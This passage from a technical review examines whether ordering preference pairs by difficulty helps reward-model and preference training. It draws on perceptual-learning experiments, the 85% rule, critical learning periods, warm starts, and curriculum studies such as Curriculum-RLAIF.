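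One of the two monkeys on QUEST chose the lower pattern so habitually that his answers were unusable. The researchers tested a third monkey with constant stimuli because they thought that method was less likely to produce such habits. Hard trials might encourage them because the animal gains less by judging carefully. If careful judgement earns a reward on 75% of trials, choosing by position lowers the animal's reward rate by only 25 percentage points, compared with 50 on trials it could always get right. This is only one animal, but its habit was a coarse heuristic that appeared under a procedure that kept most trials hard.

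The actual success rate can also differ from the intended one. In *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation*, four methods each estimated the contrast at which a person would score 70%, and participants then took a separate test at those contrasts. They scored 84% at the contrast from a classic staircase, 84–85% at those from two versions of the method of constant stimuli, and 71% at the one from a redesigned staircase. Anyone who trains a learner at a chosen success rate therefore has to check that rate on new trials.

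Experiments on hearing do compare these procedures as training. *Use of auditory learning to manage listening problems in children* reports that the procedure made very little difference to how fast adults began to learn to tell pitches apart. Even a constant set of sounds was as effective, provided the task was challenging enough. The researchers had expected a staircase to teach more than a procedure whose difficulty jumps around, because a staircase moves gradually from easy to hard and includes enough trials in which the listener can detect the target.

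Listeners may still learn from identical sounds because noise in their own hearing makes the sounds seem different, and because hard trials demand attention. Some of the gain may also come from taking the test itself. People who played Tetris between two pitch tests improved on their starting level, but not significantly more than people who did nothing in between.

Hard trials had a different effect on many children, especially younger ones. These children did well on the easy trials at the start of a three-down staircase, made mistakes when the trials became hard, and then failed on differences they had managed earlier. The researchers attributed this to lapses of attention. A reward model does not have such lapses, so we can learn little from these experiments about how hard its pairs should be, and the mathematics of gradient descent is more useful for deciding that.

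### The success rate at which learning is fastest

Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, calculate the best difficulty for a learner that sorts stimuli into two classes. A stimulus lies at a distance $\Delta$ from the boundary between the classes, which corresponds to the margin of a preference pair. The learner perceives $\Delta$ plus random noise, and it makes an error when the noise carries the stimulus across the boundary. If $\beta$ is the learner's precision (one over the spread of the noise) and $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the standardised noise, the error rate is

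$$\text{ER} = F(-\beta\Delta)$$

Learning means raising $\beta$ by gradient descent on the error rate. By the chain rule, the gradient is the product of two factors. One describes how the learner's parameters change $\beta$ and does not depend on difficulty. The other describes how much a change in $\beta$ reduces the error rate, and for symmetric noise with density $p$ its size is

$$\left|\frac{\partial\, \text{ER}}{\partial \beta}\right| = \Delta\, p(\beta\Delta)$$

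The best difficulty maximises this product of margin and noise density. A tiny margin makes the first term small, since greater precision hardly helps when there is almost nothing to perceive. A huge margin makes the second term small, since the learner already gets nearly every trial right. Writing $x = \beta\Delta$ and setting the derivative of $x\,p(x)$ to zero gives

$$p(x) + x\,p'(x) = 0$$

For Gaussian noise, $p'(x) = -x\,p(x)$, so the solution is $x = 1$ and the learner should be right 84.1% of the time. As the learner improves, $\beta$ rises and the best margin shrinks in proportion, but the best success rate stays the same.

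Wilson and colleagues also solve the equation for Laplacian and Cauchy noise, which both produce large errors more often than Gaussian noise does. They do not treat logistic noise, under which this learner's accuracy follows the Bradley–Terry formula. Its density is $\sigma(x)\,\sigma(-x)$, and the same step gives $x \tanh(x/2) = 1$, so $x \approx 1.54$.

| Noise | Density $p(x)$ | Best $x$ | Best success rate |
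|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $e^{-x^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$ | 1 | 84.1% |
| Laplacian | $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\lvert x\rvert}$ | 1 | 81.6% |
| Cauchy | $1/\big(\pi(1+x^2)\big)$ | 1 | 75.0% |
| Logistic | $\sigma(x)\,\sigma(-x)$ | 1.54 | 82.4% |

Learning speed changes little near the best success rate. With Gaussian noise, a two-down staircase would give 77% of the maximum learning speed, a three-down one 97%, and a four-down one practically all of it. Learning slows more sharply when the task is too easy, falling to 70% of the maximum at 95% correct and 26% at 99%.

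Adapting the difficulty matters much more than hitting the exact success rate. At a constant success rate, precision grows with the square root of the number of trials. If the margin never changes, the trials become too easy, and with Gaussian noise precision grows only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of the number of trials. Going from a thousand trials to a million would multiply precision by about 32 at a constant success rate and about 1.4 at a fixed margin.

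Simulations agree with the theory. In one, Wilson and colleagues trained a small network for 5,000 trials to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, or as below 5 or not. A second network, already trained, rated how hard each image was, much as an outside reward model supplies labelled margins. Whenever accuracy over the last 50 trials was above the target, the next image was harder. Among target error rates from 5% to 30%, in steps of five points, test accuracy was highest at or near 15%, where it was about ten points higher than at the worst setting. The simulations had no control trained on images in random order, so they do not show that adapting the difficulty beats shuffling.

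Wilson and colleagues also describe a Bayesian learner with perfect memory, for which the order of examples would not matter. It multiplies the probabilities of all the labels it has seen, and the product is the same in any order. This learner could still benefit from a better choice of examples, but not from sorting the ones it has. The benefit of a particular order therefore comes from the limits of gradient descent.

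### How preference training breaks the rule's assumptions

The derivation assumes that every label is right. A reward model's success rate is its agreement with the recorded preferences. On the closest pairs, label noise can limit this to about 55%, even for a perfect model. A staircase that aimed for 82% would count the disagreements as errors and return to wider margins. Under Bradley–Terry noise, it would keep a perfect model at a true gap of 1.54 and rarely show it closer pairs. An adaptive curriculum like this would automatically avoid noisy pairs, which could explain its gains as easily as it could explain those of a fixed order.

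Preference training also minimises the logistic loss instead of the error rate. Take a reward model that already ranks every pair correctly and has only to learn the scale $\beta$ of its scores, so that a pair with true gap $g$ has a predicted margin of $\beta g$. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with a true scale of 1, the average push on $\beta$ is

$$g\,\big[\sigma(g) - \sigma(\beta g)\big]$$

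While $\beta$ is near zero, this keeps growing with $g$, so the model learns most from the pairs with the widest margins. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the best gap falls to about 2.4, where 92% of labels are correct. The calculation therefore favours starting with wide margins and narrowing them, but not as far as near-ties. But it covers only the scale of the scores. A model that still has to learn which features separate two good answers may need closer pairs.

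A third assumption is that learning reduces a single kind of noise, and does so equally at every difficulty. Wilson and colleagues say this probably holds in their simple cases, but leave open whether it holds in more complex ones. The assumption rules out a cue, such as length, that works on easy pairs but misleads on hard ones.

With such a cue, a staircase limits the damage by leaving easy pairs as soon as the model ranks them correctly. In the earlier two-feature example, 300 easy pairs pushed the length weight to 2. Under a four-down staircase, the model would meet its first hard pair after only five easy ones. It would misrank that pair and return to easy ones, but it would rank the hard pairs correctly after a total of 25 easy pairs and five hard ones. It would learn to do so sooner from a shuffled, even mixture of easy and hard pairs, so in this example the staircase removes most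 of the harm of sorting but does not improve on random order.

Wilson and colleagues also assume that the learner sees one example at a time. For batches, they expect the rule to work if learning is slow relative to the batch size. If learning is fast, they suggest mixing in harder examples, because the learner will have improved by the end of the batch.

### Re-sorting preference pairs as the policy changes

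Few developers have put preference pairs on a true staircase, but some recalculate difficulty from the model in training. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Self-Improvement of LLMs via MCTS*, did this for DPO on mathematics problems. A search procedure explored many partial and complete solutions to each problem, and they paired better solutions with worse ones. They then ranked the pairs by

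$$w = r_g + \alpha\, p_g$$

where $r_g$ is the fixed gap in reward between the two solutions and $p_g$ is the difference between their log-probabilities under the current policy, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Pairs with a high $w$ came first. The policy gap changed as the policy learned, so they re-ranked the pairs before each pass through the data. To avoid overfitting to one problem, they took the top pair from every problem, then the second from every problem, and so on.

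Their control trained on the same pairs in random order:

| Model and test | Shuffled, pass 1 | Ordered, pass 1 | Shuffled, pass 2 | Ordered, pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 32.4% | 34.3% | 32.1% | 36.5% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 54.8% | 55.8% | 53.6% | 57.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 32.2% | 32.6% | 31.7% | 33.1% |

GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems. The ordered run did better every time, but the score differences after one pass are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. After two passes, the differences on GSM8K are 4.4 and 3.7 points, which are less likely to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run. They did not try the reverse order, so any systematic arrangement that spread the problems evenly might have helped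 as much as putting wide-margin pairs first.

They also varied the formula on Mistral-7B. Sorting by the fixed gap alone worked better than sorting by the policy's gap alone, and mixing the two with $\alpha = 0.5$ worked best. At $\alpha = 1$, the mixture did no better than the fixed gap alone. The policy's gap was therefore useful for adjusting the fixed gap but not for replacing it.

Their explanation for the policy's gap is that pairs with a wide gap give clearer feedback and let the model update faster. The DPO loss does not support this, because every pair starts with the same weight regardless of its gap. The gap is also computed from log-probabilities summed over all the words of each solution, which gives longer solutions lower totals. Sorting by the gap therefore tends to put pairs with a shorter chosen solution first, so the order may reflect length as well as difficulty.

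### Staged difficulty in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, developers can easily measure the learner's success rate by sampling several answers and counting the correct ones. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, used this measurement to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards those that do better than the group's average.

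GRPO learns nothing from correctness when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong. The variance of a right-or-wrong reward is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at a success rate of 50%, well below the 82–85% of the earlier calculation. A group of eight answers includes both right and wrong ones 99% of the time at a 50% success rate, but only 73% of the time at 85%. The best success rate therefore depends on what the algorithm learns from.

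Li and colleagues defined five overlapping bands of difficulty, from problems the model solved five to seven times out of eight down to those it solved one to three times. The staged curriculum moved to the next band when accuracy on a separate set of problems stopped improving. They compared it with three alternatives over three random seeds:

| Training | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.4% |
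| Fixed easy-to-hard order, from the initial model's success rates | 65.2% |
| Always the middle band (3–5 correct out of 8) | 64.5% |
| Staged, at the end of the fourth band (2–4 correct) | 65.9% |
| Staged, after 100 further updates in the hardest band (1–3 correct) | 64.1% |

Staying at the level with the strongest signal brought almost no gain over ordinary training. Moving one band harder, to the fourth, helped, but moving to the hardest band lost the gain in all three runs. The fourth-band result is fairly convincing because Li and colleagues chose that checkpoint without looking at the test, while giving each alternative its best test score from any point in training. The staged model also had fewer problems to train on.

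The drop in the hardest band is less clearly due to difficulty, because longer training may have caused part of it. In two of the three runs, accuracy on the separate problems fell by 8 to 12 points while training stayed in the fourth band. Accuracy in the middle-band runs also fell by more than two points between some neighbouring checkpoints, although their difficulty never changed.

The fixed order did nearly as well as the staged one, even though its difficulty estimates went out of date. Late in training, the model's success rate on a batch of problems was 56%, up from 40% for the initial model. Of the 270 tracked problems that started in the middle band, only 56 were still there at the end, although the ranking of all problems from easy to hard stayed similar (a correlation of 0.81). Developers can probably measure difficulty once if they only want to sort the data, but they have to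 keep measuring it to hold the model at a given success rate.

### Ordering reward models instead of pairs

The largest effect of order comes from an experiment that ordered users rather than preference pairs. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained simulated robots to move as each of many scripted users preferred, for example at a certain speed, using a separate reward model for each user. Their method, CurriPO, trains a policy for one user and then uses it as the starting point for another whose wishes are harder to satisfy.

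After each stage, CurriPO scores every saved policy with each user's reward model. A user becomes eligible once at least one saved policy scores at or above the 60th percentile of a pool of recorded behaviour, as ranked by that user's reward model. CurriPO then picks the eligible user whom the saved policies serve worst and trains a new policy for them, starting from the saved policy that suits them best. A penalty keeps the new policy close to its starting point.

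Kim and Choi tested whether order matters by shuffling the sequence of reward models that had led to each of several hard targets, keeping the number of stages and the training budget the same. Satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.61 to 0.43 for a target speed of 2 and from 0.45 to 0.13 for a target speed of 5. They also removed the eligibility threshold, so that CurriPO always selected the worst-served user, which is close to a hardest-first order. Average satisfaction dropped from 0.365 to 0.208. Thresholds between the 50th and 70th percentiles all worked about equally well.

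Order probably matters so much here because a slow robot gets almost no reward when the user wants it to run fast. Training directly on the reward model for a speed of 5 left satisfaction at 0.001, even with a much larger budget. The robot has to learn to run at intermediate speeds before the reward can guide it. Preference pairs rarely pose this problem, because the loss gives a reward model a correction from every pair of different responses from the start of training. A closer parallel is later training a policy on the finished reward model, when good responses may at first be too rare for the policy to find.

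## Training order and early data in neural networks generally

Research on ordinary image classifiers and language models is a better guide to reward models than Kim and Choi's work on robots. Researchers have trained both kinds of network on data sorted from easy to hard. They have also tested whether the data a network sees first has a lasting effect on it.

### Sorted data on image benchmarks

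Yoshua Bengio and colleagues popularized curriculum learning among machine-learning researchers in 2009. In one experiment, they trained small networks to classify drawn shapes. Networks trained first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and then on general rectangles, ellipses and triangles, made fewer errors on the general shapes than networks trained only on those. The best staged schedule also led to fewer errors than training on both sets together.

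Later work on larger datasets was less encouraging. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur tried thousands of orderings on image datasets. Each network started with a small pool of examples that grew during training, with new examples added from easy to hard, from hard to easy, or at random. The random order separates the effect of sorting from the effect of a growing pool. On standard benchmarks, it did as well as or better than both sorted orders, and none of the three improved much on ordinary training. The small gain therefore came from the growing pool, which a single pass over preference pairs lacks because each pair appears only once.

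Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur found that easy-to-hard order did help in two cases, when training time was short and when some labels were wrong. Hard-to-easy order helped in neither. Preference training usually meets both conditions. The benefit in short training fits the theory of Saglietti and colleagues that sorting mainly speeds up learning. The benefit with wrong labels fits the rival explanation that sorting helps only by postponing noisy examples. These results give some reason to expect a gain from sorting preference pairs, but they don't show that the gain would come from learning finer distinctions.

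They also found that networks learn examples in a highly consistent order even when the data is unsorted. Shuffled training therefore already contains a kind of curriculum, which may be why imposing one adds so little. In some experiments, hard-to-easy order performs best. Saglietti and colleagues suggest that poor tuning may be the reason, as it was in their model.

### Sorted data for language models

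Sorting text before pretraining has brought small gains that tend to fade as models grow. *Beyond Repetition* (2025) compared training on simplified text followed by human-written text with training on a mix of the two. At 124 million parameters, the simple-first model did slightly better, especially on language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning. At 256 million parameters, the advantage shrank or reversed.

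*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar trend in training stability. It compares Pythia models trained in random order with ones trained in three orders based on linguistic difficulty. The models went through the same sequence of learning phases under all four orders. Smaller models trained in random order had noisier gradients and more signs of instability late in training, but the differences narrowed in larger models. Because the training text came from many domains, sorting by difficulty also changed when each kind of source appeared, so difficulty may not have caused the remaining differences. Sorting preference pairs by margin could likewise sort them by subject, for example if pairs about arithmetic tend to have wide margins and pairs about poetry narrow ones.

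Model size alone can't explain whether sorting helps, because Luo and colleagues saw a clear benefit from sorting at 1.5 billion parameters with a constant learning rate. However, they sorted their text by quality rather than difficulty.

*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tried to separate the effects of data order and data selection in pretraining. Some easy-to-hard runs performed best early and then got worse. At their best checkpoints, they had not yet been trained on the hardest text, so they may have benefited only from avoiding it. To check, the researchers took the data that three such runs had used up to those checkpoints, shuffled it, and trained new models on it. These models beat the ones trained on the full shuffled dataset, so leaving out the hardest text helped. The sorted runs did better still, though this comparison somewhat favors sorting because the researchers chose both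 the runs and the stopping points by how well the sorted models had done. The results suggest that selection and order can each contribute. Developers could run the same control on preference pairs, where any test of the rival explanation must also separate the two.

Experiments on training order in reinforcement learning often lack a shuffled control. *EBPO* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) modifies GRPO by replacing each group's average score with a blend of that average and a running average over earlier prompts. The researchers used both methods to train models for one pass on mathematics problems, sorted from easy to hard by the original model's success rate. With an 8-billion-parameter model, EBPO beat GRPO by 4.0 and 6.0 percentage points on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition.

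Both methods used the same sorted data, so this result compares the methods but doesn't show the effect of the order. Han and colleagues give a reason for sorting that is specific to their method. When similar problems come together, the running average is a better estimate of how often the model should succeed on the next one. According to their proof, grouping problems by topic has the same benefit. Hard-to-easy order would have it too. The loss on a preference pair uses no running average, so this reason doesn't apply to reward models or DPO.

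### Networks that see blurred images first

If early data can permanently change what a network learns, sorting might do harm that a comparison of average scores would miss. The best-known evidence comes from *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017). The researchers had in mind children born with cataracts, who may never gain normal vision if surgery comes too late. They trained networks to classify small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes. For the first part of training, they blurred each image by shrinking it from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. Every network then trained for 160 epochs (passes through the data) on sharp images, as many as a control network that had no blurred phase.

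The networks recovered only if the blur ended within the first 40–60 epochs. Otherwise, final accuracy was much lower, with up to three times as many errors as the control. A 40-epoch period of blur reduced accuracy most when it began around epoch 30 and had little or no effect late in training.

This looks a lot like lock-in. The network could fit the blurred images with a coarse solution, and 160 epochs of training on sharp images did not fully replace it. Pure noise, which could teach the network nothing about photographs, did less lasting damage than blurring. Achille and colleagues explain that blurred images carry some information but teach the network that there is no fine structure.

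They traced the damage to particular layers by measuring how strongly the output depended on each layer's weights. A normal network relied mainly on its middle layers. A network that had seen blurred images for 100 epochs relied on higher layers, which respond to an image's overall appearance, and its middle layers stayed underdeveloped after the blur ended. The damage was greater in deeper networks, but *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found the effect even in simple networks whose layers only multiply and add. That fits the earlier calculation, in which two weights in successive layers slowed each other's recovery.

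Other kinds of early data had no such lasting effect. Networks first trained with every image upside down, or with the class labels swapped, soon caught up with the control. In both cases the images still contained fine detail, so the features the networks had learned remained useful, and they only had to use them differently.

#### Raising the learning rate again

The learning rate explains part of the damage. In the main experiment it fell by 3% every epoch, so after 100 epochs of blurred images it would be at about 5% of its starting value when training on sharp images began. Achille and colleagues argued that this decay could not be the cause, because they also found a critical period at a constant learning rate. But that constant rate was 0.001, one fiftieth of the main experiment's starting rate.

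*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) tested the remedy by resetting the learning rate to its initial value once the blur ended. This greatly reduced the loss of accuracy but did not remove it. Higher restart rates gave better recovery, while restarting at a lower rate than the schedule would have reached widened the gap. Later data could therefore repair most of the harm if training still took large enough steps. A developer who sorts preference pairs and lets the learning rate decay takes smaller steps on the later pairs.

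#### When a blurred start appeared to help

Vogelsang and colleagues proposed in 2018 that seeing blurred images at first helps vision develop, because the blur teaches newborns to combine information across a whole face. Children who gain sight late, after cataract surgery, miss that stage. In support, the researchers reported that networks trained on blurred faces and then sharp ones recognised faces better, averaged over test images with different amounts of blur.

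Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, reproduced this result and then added the missing control. All their networks trained for 500 epochs with the same number of updates:

| First 250 epochs | Last 250 epochs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | Sharp | Best average of the four original schedules |
| Sharp | Sharp | Better than blurred-first on sharp images |
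| Blurred and sharp, mixed | Blurred and sharp, mixed | Better than blurred-first at every level of blur |

The blurred-first network did well on average because it was the only one of the first two trained on any blurred images. The result favoured including both kinds of image without sorting them. Lawrence's experiment on rats had no such mixed control.

Starting with blurred images was also harmful in itself. A network trained for 500 epochs on a mixture was more accurate than one trained for 250 epochs on blurred images and then 500 on the same mixture. Features from networks trained only on sharp images also worked better for recognising new faces and indoor scenes, although Katzhendler and Weinshall ran only three or four repetitions of these comparisons.

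Evidence on whether early blur has lasting benefits is mixed. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* reports benefits that persisted after the blur ended. It contrasts these with an experiment by Avberšek and colleagues, in which networks that moved from coarse to fine images became better at recognising blurred images but kept the advantage only if blurred images stayed in the training data. On fully sharp images, those networks' internal representations did not differ from those of ordinary networks.

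### Warm starts on part of the data

Early data can do harm even when the data are sound. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) split a dataset into two random halves. They trained a network on the first half until it stopped improving, then continued on all the data (a "warm start"). They trained a control on all the data from a random initialization (a "fresh start"). The table gives accuracy on held-out images for the fresh start and then the warm start, using one of their two training algorithms. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of object, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

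| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer network (ResNet) | 78.0% → 74.4% | 41.4% → 35.0% | 93.6% → 93.5% |
| Three-layer network | 39.4% → 36.1% | 11.6% → 9.9% | 76.7% → 69.4% |
| Logistic regression | 33.8% → 33.3% | 10.2% → 9.9% | 22.4% → 22.2% |

The first half of the data came from the same distribution as the rest and contained no misleading cue, but the deep networks still usually lost accuracy. Logistic regression, whose loss is convex, lost hardly any. This matches the theory that training order has no lasting effect in a convex problem.

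Longer training did not restore the lost accuracy. In one comparison, the warm-started ResNet trained for 350 epochs on half of CIFAR-10 and then 350 more on all of it. It fitted the training images as well as the control did but was still less accurate on new ones. Even a few epochs on the first half reduced accuracy somewhat. Penalties on large weights or on confident predictions helped both networks but did not close the gap between them.

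Larger learning rates and smaller batches could close the gap, but only by erasing what the network had learned from the first half. The networks that recovered ended with weights almost unrelated to those they had at the start of the second stage, and they took about as long to train as new networks. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* also removed the gap completely by resetting the learning rate.

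Ash and Adams found a fix that takes less computation. Before the second stage, they multiplied every weight by a number below 1 and added a little random noise ("shrink and perturb"). With a factor of 0.6, networks that received CIFAR-10 in small instalments matched the accuracy of networks retrained from scratch each time, and trained much faster. A warm-started network already makes confident predictions on the old examples, so nearly all of its gradient comes from new ones. Shrinking the weights seems to help because it lowers this confidence without changing the predicted labels much, which makes the gradients from old and new examples more equal.

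The same rebalancing occurs in the two-feature reward model. After training on the easy pairs, its weights were (2, 1), and a hard pair had 109 times the gradient weight of an easy one. Multiplying both weights by 0.6 lowers the easy pair's predicted margin from 5 to 3 and moves the hard pair's from −1 to −0.6. The ratio falls to 14, and a smaller correction is then enough to rank the hard pair correctly. A developer who trains in stages could try this on the newly added scoring layer. Shrinking every weight of a pretrained language model would be riskier, because those weights also encode what the model has learned about language.

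### From many passes to one

Permanent damage is less likely in preference training than in the blur experiments. Those networks started from random weights, and blur kept them from developing detectors for fine detail, whereas a pretrained language model has already developed its features. Sorting preference pairs mostly changes how the model uses those features. Upside-down images and swapped class names had a similar effect, and the networks recovered from it.

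Preference training is also much shorter. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 40–60 epochs of blur amount to two to three million presentations, while one pass over UltraFeedback covers about 61,000 pairs. Because the model sees each pair only once, it can't memorise the easy pairs before it reaches the hard ones, the way the warm-started networks probably memorised the first half of their data.

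Fine-tuning is a warm start because it continues from pretrained weights. When Ash and Adams trained a network on one dataset and then another, the warm start usually helped if the second dataset was small. Above some size, which varied with the data and could not be predicted, training from scratch was often better. Preference datasets are tiny next to pretraining text, so starting from a pretrained model should help. But a developer who trains on easy pairs and then on an equal number of hard ones adds a second warm start, this time between datasets of similar size.

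The gradient imbalance carries over to training on preference pairs, because it requires only that the model be confident about one group of examples when another arrives. A single pass through sorted pairs creates this condition. The effect of a falling learning rate also carries over, and is probably stronger, because one pass leaves little time for slow recovery.

### Networks trained on coarse and fine discriminations

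In this literature, the networks most similar to reward models are those built to imitate perceptual learning. In *Deep Neural Networks for Modeling Visual Perceptual Learning*, Wenliang and Seitz (2018) trained a network, already pretrained on photographs of objects, to judge which way a patch of stripes had turned relative to a reference patch. The network gives each patch a single score, which represents angle rather than quality, and compares the two scores using the Bradley–Terry formula. Its training loss is the same as a reward model's.

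The researchers trained each network at one of five angles, from 10° (easy) down to 0.5° (hard), for 1,000 updates of 20 pairs, then tested it on stripes with a new width or a new reference angle. When they tested each network at its training angle, the networks trained on wide angles seemed to generalise better, as Ahissar and Hochstein had found in people. But when they tested every network at every angle, the test angle affected performance most, as Jeter and colleagues had found in people. At a given test angle, networks trained on finer angles did slightly better, so learning carried over more from hard pairs to easy ones than from easy to hard.

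Wenliang and Seitz did not train any network at two angles in succession, so they did not test order. Volk, Pack and Bakhtiari (2026) tested it in *The curriculum effect in visual learning*, using a modified version of the same network in which every layer feeds directly into the score. They trained each network on 1,000 examples, one at a time. One group trained on 500 examples at 5° and then 500 at 1°, a second trained on the two angles in random order, and a third trained only on 1°. They then tested all the networks on 1° differences in stripes half as wide.

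Networks trained on easy examples before hard ones did best, significantly better than those trained in shuffled order ($p = 0.0008$), and networks trained only on hard examples did worst. People who trained in the same three ways also did worst after hard trials alone, but easy-to-hard order gave them no advantage over shuffled order ($p = 0.84$). The easy-to-hard group had six people and the shuffled group had ten, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

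The benefit of easy examples seems to conflict with the earlier finding that finer training transferred better. The results may differ because Volk and colleagues used a twentieth as many examples, and easy examples may matter most when training is short, as they did in Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur's experiments.

Sorted networks also finished on the angle used in the test, so recent practice might have helped them. Volk and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment by varying only the mix of the first 25 examples in otherwise shuffled training. The mix ranged from one easy example for every ten hard ones to ten easy ones for every hard one. The more easy examples there were at the start, the better the networks generalised after all 1,000 ($r = 0.91$), so the first 2.5% of training had an effect that the rest did not remove.

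Almost all learning took place in the weights that connect existing features to the score. About 150 units determined most of each network's decisions, and this set was largely fixed within 200 steps. Easy examples led the network to rely on units that responded to fewer kinds of feature and were more sensitive to orientation, which the task required. Hard examples led it to rely on a more varied set, including some units that didn't help with the new stripes. A new network trained on hard examples using only the 150 units from a network with an easy start generalised better than the easy-to-hard networks. The advantage of the easy start therefore came largely from which features the network learned to rely on.

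The link between relying on fewer kinds of feature and generalising better did not hold for every network design tested, and the experiments had no hard-to-easy group. But a reward model also starts from a pretrained network with a new scoring layer and is usually trained on each pair once, so the same early choice of features is plausible in reward models. In the stripe task, orientation separated the easy pairs and was also the right feature for the hard pairs. If length best separates a reward model's easy pairs, the same process would select length. The sorted networks kept nearly all of their 150 units when the hard examples arrived at step 500, but there was little reason for training to replace them, because orientation still gave the right answers.

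## Order experiments on reward models

A reward model for language can rely on many more cues than the networks that judged stripes. The most detailed experiment on training order for such models is in Curriculum-RLAIF (Lin et al., Findings of ACL 2026). RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model, rather than people, labels the preference pairs.

### How Curriculum-RLAIF builds its pairs

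Most developers who sort by margin start with existing pairs and measure them. Lin and colleagues instead generate pairs whose margins should differ by design. A model writes some responses with no special instruction, and others under instructions to do the task well or badly, for example to be harmless or harmful. Combining these responses gives four kinds of pair, one for each stage of training:

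| Stage | Chosen response | Rejected response | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contrastive pairs | Written to be good | Written to be bad | The instructions |
| 2. Bridging pairs, lower | No instruction | Written to be bad | The instructions |
| 3. Bridging pairs, upper | Written to be good | No instruction | The instructions |
| 4. Random pairs | No instruction | No instruction | LLaMA-3.3-70B, a language model |

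Each stage uses a quarter of the prompts. The reward model trains with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, then scores responses while Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains the policy. Lin and colleagues tested this on three tasks (harmless replies, helpful replies and summaries) with Gemma-1-2B, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, whose names give their sizes in billions of parameters. They report each policy's win rate against its base model on 1,000 prompts, as judged by GPT-4o.

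Their example from the harmlessness task shows why this order might cause lock-in. A user complains about a neighbour's loud music. The response written to be harmless is sympathetic, and the one written to be harmful contains swear words. The two responses written without instructions are both polite, and differ only in that one offers sympathy and the other suggests talking to the neighbour. A reward model could get the first stage right by penalising swear words, but that would not help it in the last stage.

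The stages also differ in label noise, which Lin and colleagues checked in two ways. They first took 500 of the confidence-rated summary pairs at each of four confidence levels. As confidence fell, LLaMA-3.3-70B's labels and the scores of an 8B reward model trained on AI labels both agreed less often with the human labels. Some of these disagreements may be human errors, since the annotators were unsure.

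They then had GPT-4o judge whether the chosen response in each bridging pair was actually the better one. The label was wrong in 11–15% of the 2B model's pairs, 4–9% of the 8B model's and 1–3% of the 32B model's. For every model and task, errors were more common in the third stage than in the second. Training from easy to hard therefore also tends to mean going from clean labels to noisy ones, as it does when developers sort existing pairs.

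### Changing the order of the stages

Lin and colleagues then trained on the same four kinds of pair with the stages reversed, and with the stages in random order. These are the policies' win rates against their base models:

| Base model | Order of stages | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B | Easy to hard | 92% | 93% | 88% |
| | Random | 85% | 85% | 82% |
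| | Hard to easy | 82% | 81% | 75% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Easy to hard | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| | Random | 86% | 87% | 85% |
| | Hard to easy | 80% | 82% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Easy to hard | 96% | 97% | 95% |
| | Random | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| | Hard to easy | 89% | 91% | 87% |

Easy-to-hard order beat random stage order in all nine comparisons, by six to eight points. With 1,000 judgements, each win rate has a standard error of about one point, so the choice of prompts can't explain gaps this large. Differences between training runs could explain part of them. Win rates in the main experiments had standard deviations of one to four points over five runs, but no standard deviations are reported for the order comparison.

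The reversed runs finished on the easy, contrastive pairs, so they differ from the easy-to-hard runs in both how they started and how they ended. The other baselines help separate these two effects. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task, reversed training won 83.1% of comparisons, slightly less than the 85.4% for training on contrastive pairs alone. This suggests that the easy pairs at the end undid much of what the models had learned from the hard ones.

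The easy-to-hard runs finished on random pairs, which resemble the responses a reward model has to score during reinforcement learning. That may explain part of their success, but the earlier stages must have helped too, because training on random pairs alone had an average win rate of only 87.3%, compared with 93.4% for the full curriculum. The earlier stages may have helped because they came first or because they added clearer examples.

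Training on a shuffled mixture of all four kinds of pairs would separate these explanations, but Lin and colleagues did not do this. Their "disordered" control shuffles the order of the stages but keeps the pairs of each kind together, and the appendix on curriculum designs does not add a control that shuffles individual pairs. If the four stages are in random order, training has only a one-in-four chance of ending on random pairs, so most such runs would also end unsuitably. In a true shuffle, the reward model would keep seeing every kind of pair until the end. The experiment shows that some orders of the stages work much better than others, but it does not show that sorting beats ordinary training on the same data.

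Another design started with only contrastive pairs and gradually replaced them with random ones, like the main curriculum but without the bridging pairs. It averaged 88.2%, about five points below the main curriculum and only one point above training on random pairs alone. Moving from easy to hard therefore gave little benefit without the bridging pairs. A different design replaced the bridging pairs with comparisons between an ordinary response and deliberately improved or worsened versions of it, and averaged 90.2%.

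### Three ways of scoring difficulty

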